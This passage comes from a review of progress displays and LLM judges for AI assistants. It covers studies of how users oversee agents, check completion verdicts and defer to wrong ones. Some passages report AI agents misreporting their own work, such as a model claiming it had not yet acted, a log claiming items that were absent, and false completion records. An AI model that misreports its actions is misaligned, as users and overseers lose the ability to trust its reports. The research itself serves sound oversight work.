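According to Twilio, the check takes the customer's main goal from the opening turns and ignores follow-up tasks. A conversation in which the customer gets a password reset but later fails to get a refund could therefore count as RESOLVED. The label also depends on the customer explicitly or implicitly confirming the result, which is weak evidence because satisfied customers in the GAUGE study often had failed tasks. Twilio warns that a conversation can end politely and count as RESOLVED even though the assistant gave the wrong refund window. It recommends also running a check that compares the assistant's factual claims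 with the company's documents, stored customer data and the conversation. This second check should catch a misquoted policy, but it could miss a false claim that the assistant had issued a refund.

Customers can't object to a verdict they never see. If the company looks for failures only among UNRESOLVED conversations, it will miss those the judge wrongly marked RESOLVED, so it should also read a random sample of RESOLVED conversations. It can't narrow the search by the judge's reason because the reporting tool doesn't filter on the reason field.

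### Should unfinished steps be visible?

Hiding unfinished steps makes the judge's mistakes harder to notice. If the judge misses a completed step, nothing appears on the bar, and the student may not realise that anything should have. A full list would show the step as still open, so the student could notice the mistake. A false completion is also easier to miss when the student can't see which steps remain. Hiding the steps probably mattered less in the RSA study than it would elsewhere, because the students had the main steps on paper.

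A full list has problems too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, points out that a displayed plan is useful only if it matches what the agent does after tool results change the situation. A customer might see "refund the headphones" on the list for several turns after the shop has decided to send a replacement. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps to review, which may make users less inclined to oversee it. For most tasks, a short list of finished and unfinished outcomes that the user would recognise seems better than a progress bar alone or a log of every action.

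### A percentage or separate marks?

Suppose a customer's request has five subtasks, two of them complete, and the judge wrongly marks the refund complete. A progress percentage would rise from 40% to 60% without showing which subtask changed. If each subtask has its own mark, the customer can see that the refund is marked complete and check their bank account.

Percentages also fall when the user adds goals. If a user has completed four of five goals and adds three more, progress drops from 80% to 50%. A count makes the reason clear because it changes from "4 of 5 done" to "4 of 8 done".

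A simpler display that shows only a stage, such as "ready to act" or "partly done", can still be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found that errors in the assistants' own stage reports clustered within conversations. For the three assistants whose accuracy dropped most in the middle of the task, every mid-task report was wrong in 44% to 67% of conversations with at least two mid-task checks. A display using those reports would usually stay on the wrong stage instead of flickering, so smoothing it wouldn't help. In one successful run, GPT-5.5 twice reported that it was ready to act when it had already changed something. A user who believed that report might ask for the same change again.

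The /goal command shows time, turn and token counts instead of an estimated percentage. These counts remain accurate when the judge is wrong, but they only measure effort. After 40 turns, the work could be nearly finished or the assistant could be making no progress. The counts also restart when the user resumes a saved session, so they can leave out most of the work.

### The verdict alone, or with its reason?

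Showing the reason for a progress judgment lets the user check it. In a test of *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for examining systems of several agents, one participant saw no real improvement after the agents changed their plan, but the system counted the change as progress. She opened the details and found that the agents seemed to have overlooked information from earlier plans in their assessment. A green tick alone would not have shown her why the system's assessment differed from hers.

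One OnGoal user changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the judge's examples. That may have been the right decision, but a convincing explanation could also persuade users to accept a wrong verdict.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what kind of explanation to show. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed web-research tasks that Magentic-UI had finished and decided whether each answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to screenshots, or a checklist of requirements followed by the agent's assumptions.

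| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written justification | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The three summaries covered different tasks, and each had only two wrong answers and one right one, so the ranking is tentative. A later interface built around the checklist did not make people meaningfully more accurate.

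The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record described it as complete, even if the record was false. The checklists therefore worked like a progress judge that treats the transcript's claims as true, and people using them still misjudged about a third of the wrong answers.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, while others pointed to supporting evidence. This suggests that the reason given for marking a subtask complete should state the result that meets the completion condition, with the assistant's steps available to anyone who wants them. For example, "The shop's system shows a refund of £40" is easier to check than "The assistant found the order, confirmed eligibility and processed the refund".

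Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. For example, the agent had assumed the user would bring no guests when it calculated the cost of a museum membership. A progress display could also state its assumptions, as in "Flight booked, assuming no checked bag". The verdict may be correct by the judge's rule but wrong for the user, and only the user can notice that.

### Should the display show failures?

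Jeong and colleagues left failures out because repeated negative feedback might discourage students. They acknowledge that including failures would give a fuller picture and suggest that humour might soften them. Leaving out a wrong calculation is reasonable in a lesson, where the student can try again. If a payment fails, though, an unchanged progress bar looks the same as it would if the payment were still pending, so the customer may wait for days.

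OnGoal's red symbols attract attention. One participant said that red was surprising and made them want to find and fix the contradiction. But when the judge is wrong, the user may rewrite a good paragraph to turn a symbol green. Labels can also mislead users. The label "ignore" confused another participant when the part of the text that mattered to them still met the goal.

A display also needs to distinguish failure from work that isn't due yet. Twilio has another check, Script Adherence, which can guide human call-centre staff during a conversation. It marks every item in a script either Succeeded or Failed, so a closing recap would presumably count as failed until the end of the call. A third label, "Not yet", would be more accurate and would make real failures easier to see.

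In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, a visible failure could prompt a closer look, but the effect did not always last. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A progress judge could help by naming the missing evidence, for example "No test has covered the login page".

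### Interrupting or updating quietly

The Conversation Progress Guide uses both methods. Markers appear on a progress bar without interrupting the student, and the final verdict opens a window. If the final verdict is wrong, the student can continue, but they may never notice a wrong marker if they aren't looking at the bar. The window can also help when the verdict is right. One student in the comparison group, who had no progress bar, reported trying repeatedly without realising they already had the correct answer.

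A window with no explanation can be confusing, as it was for P7. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, students will probably learn to dismiss the window without reading it. Showing the judge's evidence in the window, such as the encrypted message it had accepted, would give them a reason to read it.

If updates appear quietly, people who return later need a record of what they missed. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked, but found its long record hard to review afterwards. One of them read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two. A short list of what changed while the user was away would be easier to read, but it should be based on the contents of the basket rather than the log.

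When /goal runs from a script with the default text output, nothing appears until the loop ends, so a long task can look stuck. The user can choose an output format that prints each message as it arrives. If the judge keeps wrongly returning "not yet met", the user can notice this from the messages and stop the process before it uses more tokens.

### Showing that the judge is unsure

A display could show how confident the judge is, but a number alone may confuse users. "Refund: 70%" could mean that 70% of the work is done, that there is a 70% chance the refund has gone through, or that the customer will get 70% of the money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that even a well-calibrated probability has little practical value if the user can't tell what it refers to.

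*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators for chatbots' factual claims, compares percentages, category labels and plain language. Earlier work it reviews found that percentages can improve people's decisions and help them trust a system to the right degree, but that people can struggle to interpret and act on them. People's reactions to uncertainty expressed in words depend heavily on the phrasing. For progress, the most useful wording probably states what is still unconfirmed, as in "The shop has accepted the refund, but the bank has not confirmed it." *Less Interaction But More Explanation* proposes messages of this kind for agents, such as a note that an agent relied on limited sources.

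*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people worked on a puzzle with an AI that sometimes made wrong moves. With default messages and a limited view of what the AI was doing, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50). When the messages described the AI's move in detail and included its uncertainty, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

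The benefit depended on attaching the warnings to the right moves. The AI's own measure of uncertainty identified errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. When warnings were based on that measure, people deferred to them but didn't make better decisions. Advani's judges did little better at spotting false successes, so showing users the judges' confidence might not help much either. A team should check that low confidence predicts wrong verdicts before displaying it. Until then, it is safer to base "not confirmed" on a plain fact, such as a missing receipt.

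### Can the user correct the judge?

None of the four systems lets the person in the conversation change a verdict directly. In the Conversation Progress Guide, a student can reject the final verdict by continuing the conversation, but Jeong and colleagues describe no way to remove a wrong marker or add a missing one. A /goal user can clear the goal after a wrong "not yet met" verdict, or set it again with a more precise condition after a wrong "met".

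OnGoal users can add goals, protect them from merging, restore merged ones and mark them complete. If the judge wrongly decides that a reply ignores a goal, the user can mark the goal complete to stop further checks, but the wrong verdict stays in the history. Coscia and colleagues turned these controls off for their study, and participants were frustrated that they couldn't influence the judgments. The researchers suggest adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, letting users edit a verdict or request a new one, and using examples of what the user meant to improve the judge's instructions.

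The weight a user's correction gets should depend on the subtask. If the user says the tone of their article is fine, the system should accept that. If a customer says a refund hasn't arrived, the system should reopen the subtask and check the payment record, because the customer may have looked at the wrong account.

The program should also store the correction separately and pass it to the judge, because a judge that rereads the conversation each turn could otherwise restore the wrong verdict one message later. The program should pass the correction to the assistant too, or the assistant may keep treating an unfinished subtask as done.

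Users' corrections can provide labels for calibrating the judge, but they are a skewed sample. Users correct the mistakes they notice, and they can easily miss a subtask wrongly marked complete when the work happens out of sight. They are also more likely to complain about a missing tick for work they know they have done than about a wrong tick they were hoping to see. Tuning the judge only on these corrections could therefore make it too lenient.

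## Does showing progress help users?

Three small studies, with 72 participants in total, have compared an assistant that displays progress with a similar one that doesn't. They rely mainly on participants' self-reports, and none measured how often the judge was right.

### Does a progress bar build confidence?

Jeong and colleagues designed the Conversation Progress Guide to raise *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do a particular task. To test it, they randomly divided 22 computer science students into two groups. One group did the RSA exercise with the guide and the other with ordinary chat. Before and after the exercise, the students answered six questions about their confidence, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

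Confidence rose in both groups. The table gives each rise as an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the change in the average score divided by a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary. If the average rose from 2 to 3 and the standard deviation was 0.8, d would be 1.25.

| Confidence in | With the guide | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the basic concepts | 1.13 | 1.98 |
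| Obtaining the private key from the primes | 1.51 | 1.04 |
| Calculating the public key | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Deriving the private key from the public key | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Encrypting the message | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Explaining the whole process | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.22 |

Jeong and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the guide improved self-efficacy significantly more than ordinary chat did. The effect was larger with the guide on three of the six questions, and the averages are almost identical. The widest gap in the table is on understanding the basic concepts, where ordinary chat had the larger effect.

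The statistical tests don't support the claim either, because they compare each group's scores before and after the exercise, not one group's gains with the other's. The gains were significant on all six questions with the guide, and on all but the public key question with ordinary chat. This difference in significance doesn't establish that the gains themselves differ. Testing that would require calculating each student's gain and comparing the two groups' gains.

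The groups also didn't differ significantly on any of the other measures. Students with the guide took an average of 649 seconds, versus 613 for ordinary chat (p = 0.897), and asked 8.8 questions, versus 11.5 (p = 0.365). Mental workload and satisfaction were similar too. Jeong and colleagues take the workload result as a sign that the guide adds no burden, but the study was too small to show that. With 11 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was very large, at least about 1.25 standard deviations.

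The guide is supposed to build confidence through a series of small successes, but it didn't work that way for two students. P7 put every subtask into one prompt and so had no such series. P14 got the correct encrypted message but didn't recognise it as the answer, kept repeating the encryption and eventually abandoned the experiment.

Jeong and colleagues don't say whether P14 had the guide or ordinary chat. If P14 had the guide, it failed to convey the most important verdict; otherwise, the case illustrates the problem the guide is meant to solve. The paper attributes a very similar comment to P10, a student in the ordinary chat group, so the two labels may refer to the same person.

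The study didn't test whether students could encrypt a message by themselves afterwards, so even a clear gain in confidence wouldn't have shown that they had learned how. Because the chatbot was prone to errors, some students may have become more confident in a wrong method.

### Does goal tracking save time and effort?

Coscia and colleagues measured more of what people did when they tested OnGoal, the writing interface that marks whether each reply meets the user's goals. They randomly assigned ten people to OnGoal and ten to a plain chat interface. Each person had 15 minutes to write a five-paragraph article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting preferences. Both interfaces listed the same six goals, but only OnGoal showed the judge's verdicts and explanations.

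After each reply, participants had to *evaluate* whether it met one randomly chosen goal and *review* whether the replies so far had met that goal consistently. When the writing was over, they could recheck their answers without time pressure. The table gives the average time for each activity.

| Activity | Plain chat | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 66.5 seconds | 56.8 seconds |
| Evaluating | 29.8 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
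| Reviewing | 19.7 seconds | 24.4 seconds |
| Rechecking an evaluation afterwards | 20.2 seconds | 26.6 seconds |
| Rechecking a review afterwards | 16.8 seconds | 30.0 seconds |

People using OnGoal saved time only on reading, and the evidence for even that is weak, although the paper's abstract reports that they spent less time achieving their goals. The first three averages add up to 116 seconds for plain chat and 115 seconds for OnGoal, so the time saved on reading went into checking. The only reasonably clear difference is in the last row, where people with OnGoal spent longer on their reviews when they had the time. The interface may have encouraged careful checking, or it may have given them more to look at.

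People reported less effort and mental demand with OnGoal than with plain chat. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the effort of reviewing at 2.0 with OnGoal and 3.2 with plain chat, and mental demand at 2.7 and 3.9, respectively. One participant said they no longer had to think about the goals all the time. Another, using plain chat, spent so long reading the conversation that they didn't notice grammatical errors until the end.

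The task probably favoured OnGoal, because participants had to keep answering the kind of question its display helps answer. Ordinary users may not check every reply against a list of goals, so OnGoal might save them less effort. Coscia and colleagues also fixed the goals in advance, so the study doesn't show whether tracking helps when people change their goals.

The study also doesn't show that OnGoal led to better articles, because nobody independently rated them. The judge ran in the background of the plain interface too, which allows a rough comparison. It marked an average of 3.7 goals as confirmed with OnGoal and 3.8 with plain chat. Participants in both groups took a similar number of turns, usually three to five.

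### Do users adopt the judge's opinion?

The judge confirmed about as many goals in both groups, but people using OnGoal were more likely to think the replies had met their goals. They also agreed with the judge more often than people who couldn't see its verdicts.

Confidence followed the same pattern. Without the display, people's confidence in their own assessments averaged 4.2 out of 5 whether or not they agreed with the hidden verdict. With the display, it averaged 4.7 when they agreed and 3.5 when they disagreed. The 3.5 average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.6), but Coscia and colleagues think seeing the verdict probably influenced people's confidence.

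This influence is useful when the judge is right, because it makes people more confident in correct assessments and more doubtful about wrong ones. When the judge is wrong, the effect is reversed. We can't tell from the study which happened more often, though participants gave the verdicts only a middling rating for accuracy.

Some people resisted the judge, and one reported spending a lot of effort going against the system when it disagreed with them. Once this participant had formed an opinion of how well the system worked, they came to rely on glancing at the timeline. That saves effort, but it lets an early impression of the judge determine how closely someone checks its later verdicts.

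### Can a display reveal progress in someone's thinking?

Some goals, such as coping better with anxiety, have no visible product. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for conversations about such goals. Its system, Thought-GPS, uses a chatbot to guide people through *cognitive restructuring*, a cognitive behavioural therapy technique in which a person examines a distressing thought and looks for a more balanced one.

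While the conversation continues, background AI agents look for five kinds of progress in the user's messages:

- naming a thought or feeling
- recognising a pattern in one's thinking
- checking a thought against the facts
- finding a more balanced view
- choosing a next step

When the system finds an example, a card for that category lights up. The user can open it to see the relevant words from their message and an explanation of why they may indicate progress. So the system counts promising moments but doesn't judge whether a goal is complete.

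Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 US adults to two groups of 15 for a single session. Both groups talked to the same chatbot and received a written summary at the end, but only one group saw the live markers. That group's summary was also organised by the five categories, so the study can't separate the effect of live feedback from the effect of the categories.

Afterwards, people answered 19 questions about the conversation, their reflection and their goals. The group with markers gave clearly higher ratings on six of them, including clarity about how they might change, enjoyment of exploring their goals and motivation to continue. The markers multiplied the odds of a higher clarity rating by about five, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) ran from 1.2 to 27. Anxiety also fell more during the session in the group with markers, while the effects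 on mood and stress were uncertain.

These results are more promising than those for the RSA guide because they come from direct comparisons between the groups. But with 19 questions, about one might show a clear difference by chance, and the answers are all self-reports. People who have just been shown their progress may also feel they ought to report some.

Participants didn't confuse a lit card with reaching their goal. One said they hadn't progressed towards it yet but now had a plan. Another, who saw no markers, wanted to spend more time with family at weekends and pointed out that this couldn't happen inside a chatbot. A third objected when the system treated a real shortage of money mainly as a pattern of thinking. If a display uses "progress" for both a new insight and a changed situation, it should show which one has occurred.

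The live markers also distracted from the conversation. One participant said that checking them made parts of the exchange feel more mechanical, and another found it hard to keep stepping in and out of an emotional discussion. Those who had used the markers were split roughly evenly between wanting feedback during the conversation and afterwards. A display could highlight a message unobtrusively and wait for a natural pause to explain it, as Xu and colleagues also suggest.

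No participant reported disagreeing with a marker, and only two used the rating buttons. This is weak evidence that the markers were accurate. People may be reluctant to dispute a marker that credits them with an insight, especially with a researcher watching. A clinical psychologist on the research team reviewed the markers, but the team did not fully validate them.

*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested a coaching system over a longer period. The system helps university students set goals and shows their progress on a dashboard. The coach itself estimates progress from what students report, so there is no separate judge. The thirty students who completed the one-week trial rated goal tracking the most useful part of the dashboard, at 3.80 out of 5. One said the tracker encouraged them to make an effort.

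The study had no comparison group and no version without the dashboard, so it didn't measure the effect of displaying progress. Using the dashboard became optional after four days. From then on, 11 students continued daily, 11 used it less often and 8 stopped, mostly for reasons such as exams. Some students ignored parts of the dashboard that seemed inaccurate to them.

### What happens when the display is wrong?

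A brief search found no experiment that deliberately gave people wrong verdicts from a conversational progress judge and measured the effect on trust, checking or stopping. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants see one of five versions of an AI system, decide whether its answers are correct and separately rate how much they trust it. A similar experiment on progress displays could vary whether a subtask is really complete and record whether people check it before moving on.

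The closest evidence comes from programming lessons. In *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (2022), Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues studied a panel that showed four objectives beside a student's program, which had to draw a square spiral. After every edit, software compared the code with features of earlier students' correct solutions. An objective turned green when the software found the required features and red if one of them later disappeared.

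The panel was right in 76% of the cases the researchers scored. That figure includes many marks that appeared slightly early or late, and counting them as errors could reduce it to 55%. The false-positive rate was 39%, but the researchers left out the unfinished objectives that the panel had correctly left unmarked. Including them, as is usual, would lower the rate.

One cause of false green marks resembles judging a subtask complete because the conversation mentioned its topic. For the objective about the number of rotations, the software looked for one loop inside another but ignored the numbers in the loops, so a student could turn it green with a loop that ran the wrong number of times.

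These mistakes misled some students. In one case, the panel marked all four objectives complete when experts judged that none were, and the student kept the incorrect code. In another, the panel wrongly marked the objective of creating a reusable block complete, and the student never created one. Across the class, Shabrina and colleagues link wrong feedback to students working longer and submitting incorrect or partly correct programs.

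The panel also seems to have helped some people. Two students who had given up on the exercise without the panel returned when it became available and succeeded. One had given up after 18 minutes and needed 30 minutes with the panel, while the other had given up after 17 minutes and then succeeded in 14. But both had already practised on the same problem, so the panel may not be the only reason they succeeded. Of the 27 students in the class, 25 ended with a working program, but there was no comparison group.

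A larger study gives better evidence on why people miss a false "complete". Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), asked students in an introductory programming course to explain short pieces of code in plain English. An automatic grader marked each answer right or wrong, and the screen always showed example answers. To produce enough errors, the researchers set the grader to mark every answer to two questions right and every answer to another two wrong. The students then answered slightly altered versions of all the questions.

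The table shows what happened when a student's first answer was wrong. Some students took an online survey, and others talked through their work with an interviewer.

| Setting | Mark given to the wrong answer | Students recognised it was wrong | Correct on the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Wrong | 77% | 32% |
| Survey | Right | 4% | 10% |
| Interview | Wrong | 68% | 37% |
| Interview | Right | 32% | 28% |

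The 4% is probably too low, because survey participants had to press a button to report a grading error, and nearly half said they hadn't reported every error they noticed. In the interviews, which avoid this problem, students still missed about two thirds of the false "right" marks. The researchers couldn't randomly assign students to write wrong answers, but after adjusting for differences such as the question and the student's confidence, they still found that a false "right" mark reduced the chance of a correct answer later.

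The correct answers were on the screen, but many students skimmed or skipped them once they saw they had passed. Others seemed unwilling to accept that an answer marked right was wrong. Stronger students noticed fewer of these errors than weaker ones, possibly because they were more confident in their answers. Showing evidence beside a green tick may therefore not be enough, because users who see the tick may not read the evidence. Asking the user to confirm one specific result before the tick appears might work better, though the study didn't test that.

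The opposite error, marking a correct answer wrong, was less consistently harmful. It reduced later performance in the survey but not in the interviews, where students had to explain their thinking. This is another reason for a judge to lean towards "incomplete" in a learning task.

People can also defer to a verdict that is too harsh. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed students' work with deliberately wrong grades. The researchers told some teachers that an AI system had graded the work and others that a colleague had. Teachers were more likely to leave an unfairly harsh grade in place when they believed it came from AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the unfairness of these harsh grades was 22% larger with the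 AI label, and that there was no significant difference between the labels when the grade was too generous.

In a progress display, a harsh grade corresponds to marking finished work "not yet met", and a generous grade to marking unfinished work "complete". Teachers corrected generous grades at similar rates under both labels, but this doesn't mean they reliably caught those errors. The teachers were also checking someone else's work, and a user who knows what they have done may be quicker to object.

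Trust can fall sharply when people do notice an error. *ReUseIt* (2025), which tested a system for automating tasks on websites, reports that users' trust can collapse when an agent misreports what it has done, though it cites only two participants for this. If most false completions go unnoticed, as they did in the grading study, users will have little reason to lower their trust to the level the judge deserves.

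### Do people stop too early, or give up?

Experiments with online surveys have used much larger samples to test whether progress bars keep people going, and the effects are small. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes an experiment with more than 25,000 people. Of those shown no progress bar, 87.5% finished the survey, compared with 86.8% of those shown one at the top of the page, a difference of about three people in every 400.

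Smaller studies, by contrast, found slightly higher completion rates with a progress indicator. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* reviews one in which 89.9% of people finished with an indicator and 86.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People with the indicator took longer (22.7 minutes compared with 19.8). In another study in the same review, 11.3% dropped out with an indicator and 12.6% without.

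A progress bar can discourage people if it shows more work remaining than there is. A judge that misses completed subtasks has the same effect, so some users could abandon a task that is nearly finished. The survey results suggest that this effect would usually be modest, but progress bars in surveys are normally much more accurate than a judge reading a conversation.

Surveys can't show how many people would stop too early because of a false "complete", because a questionnaire ends when its questions run out, whatever the bar shows. In a conversation, the user often decides when to stop, and may stop because the progress bar is full. The nearest example is the programming students who submitted incorrect work after false green marks, but that study had no group without the panel, so it can't show how many would have submitted the same work anyway.
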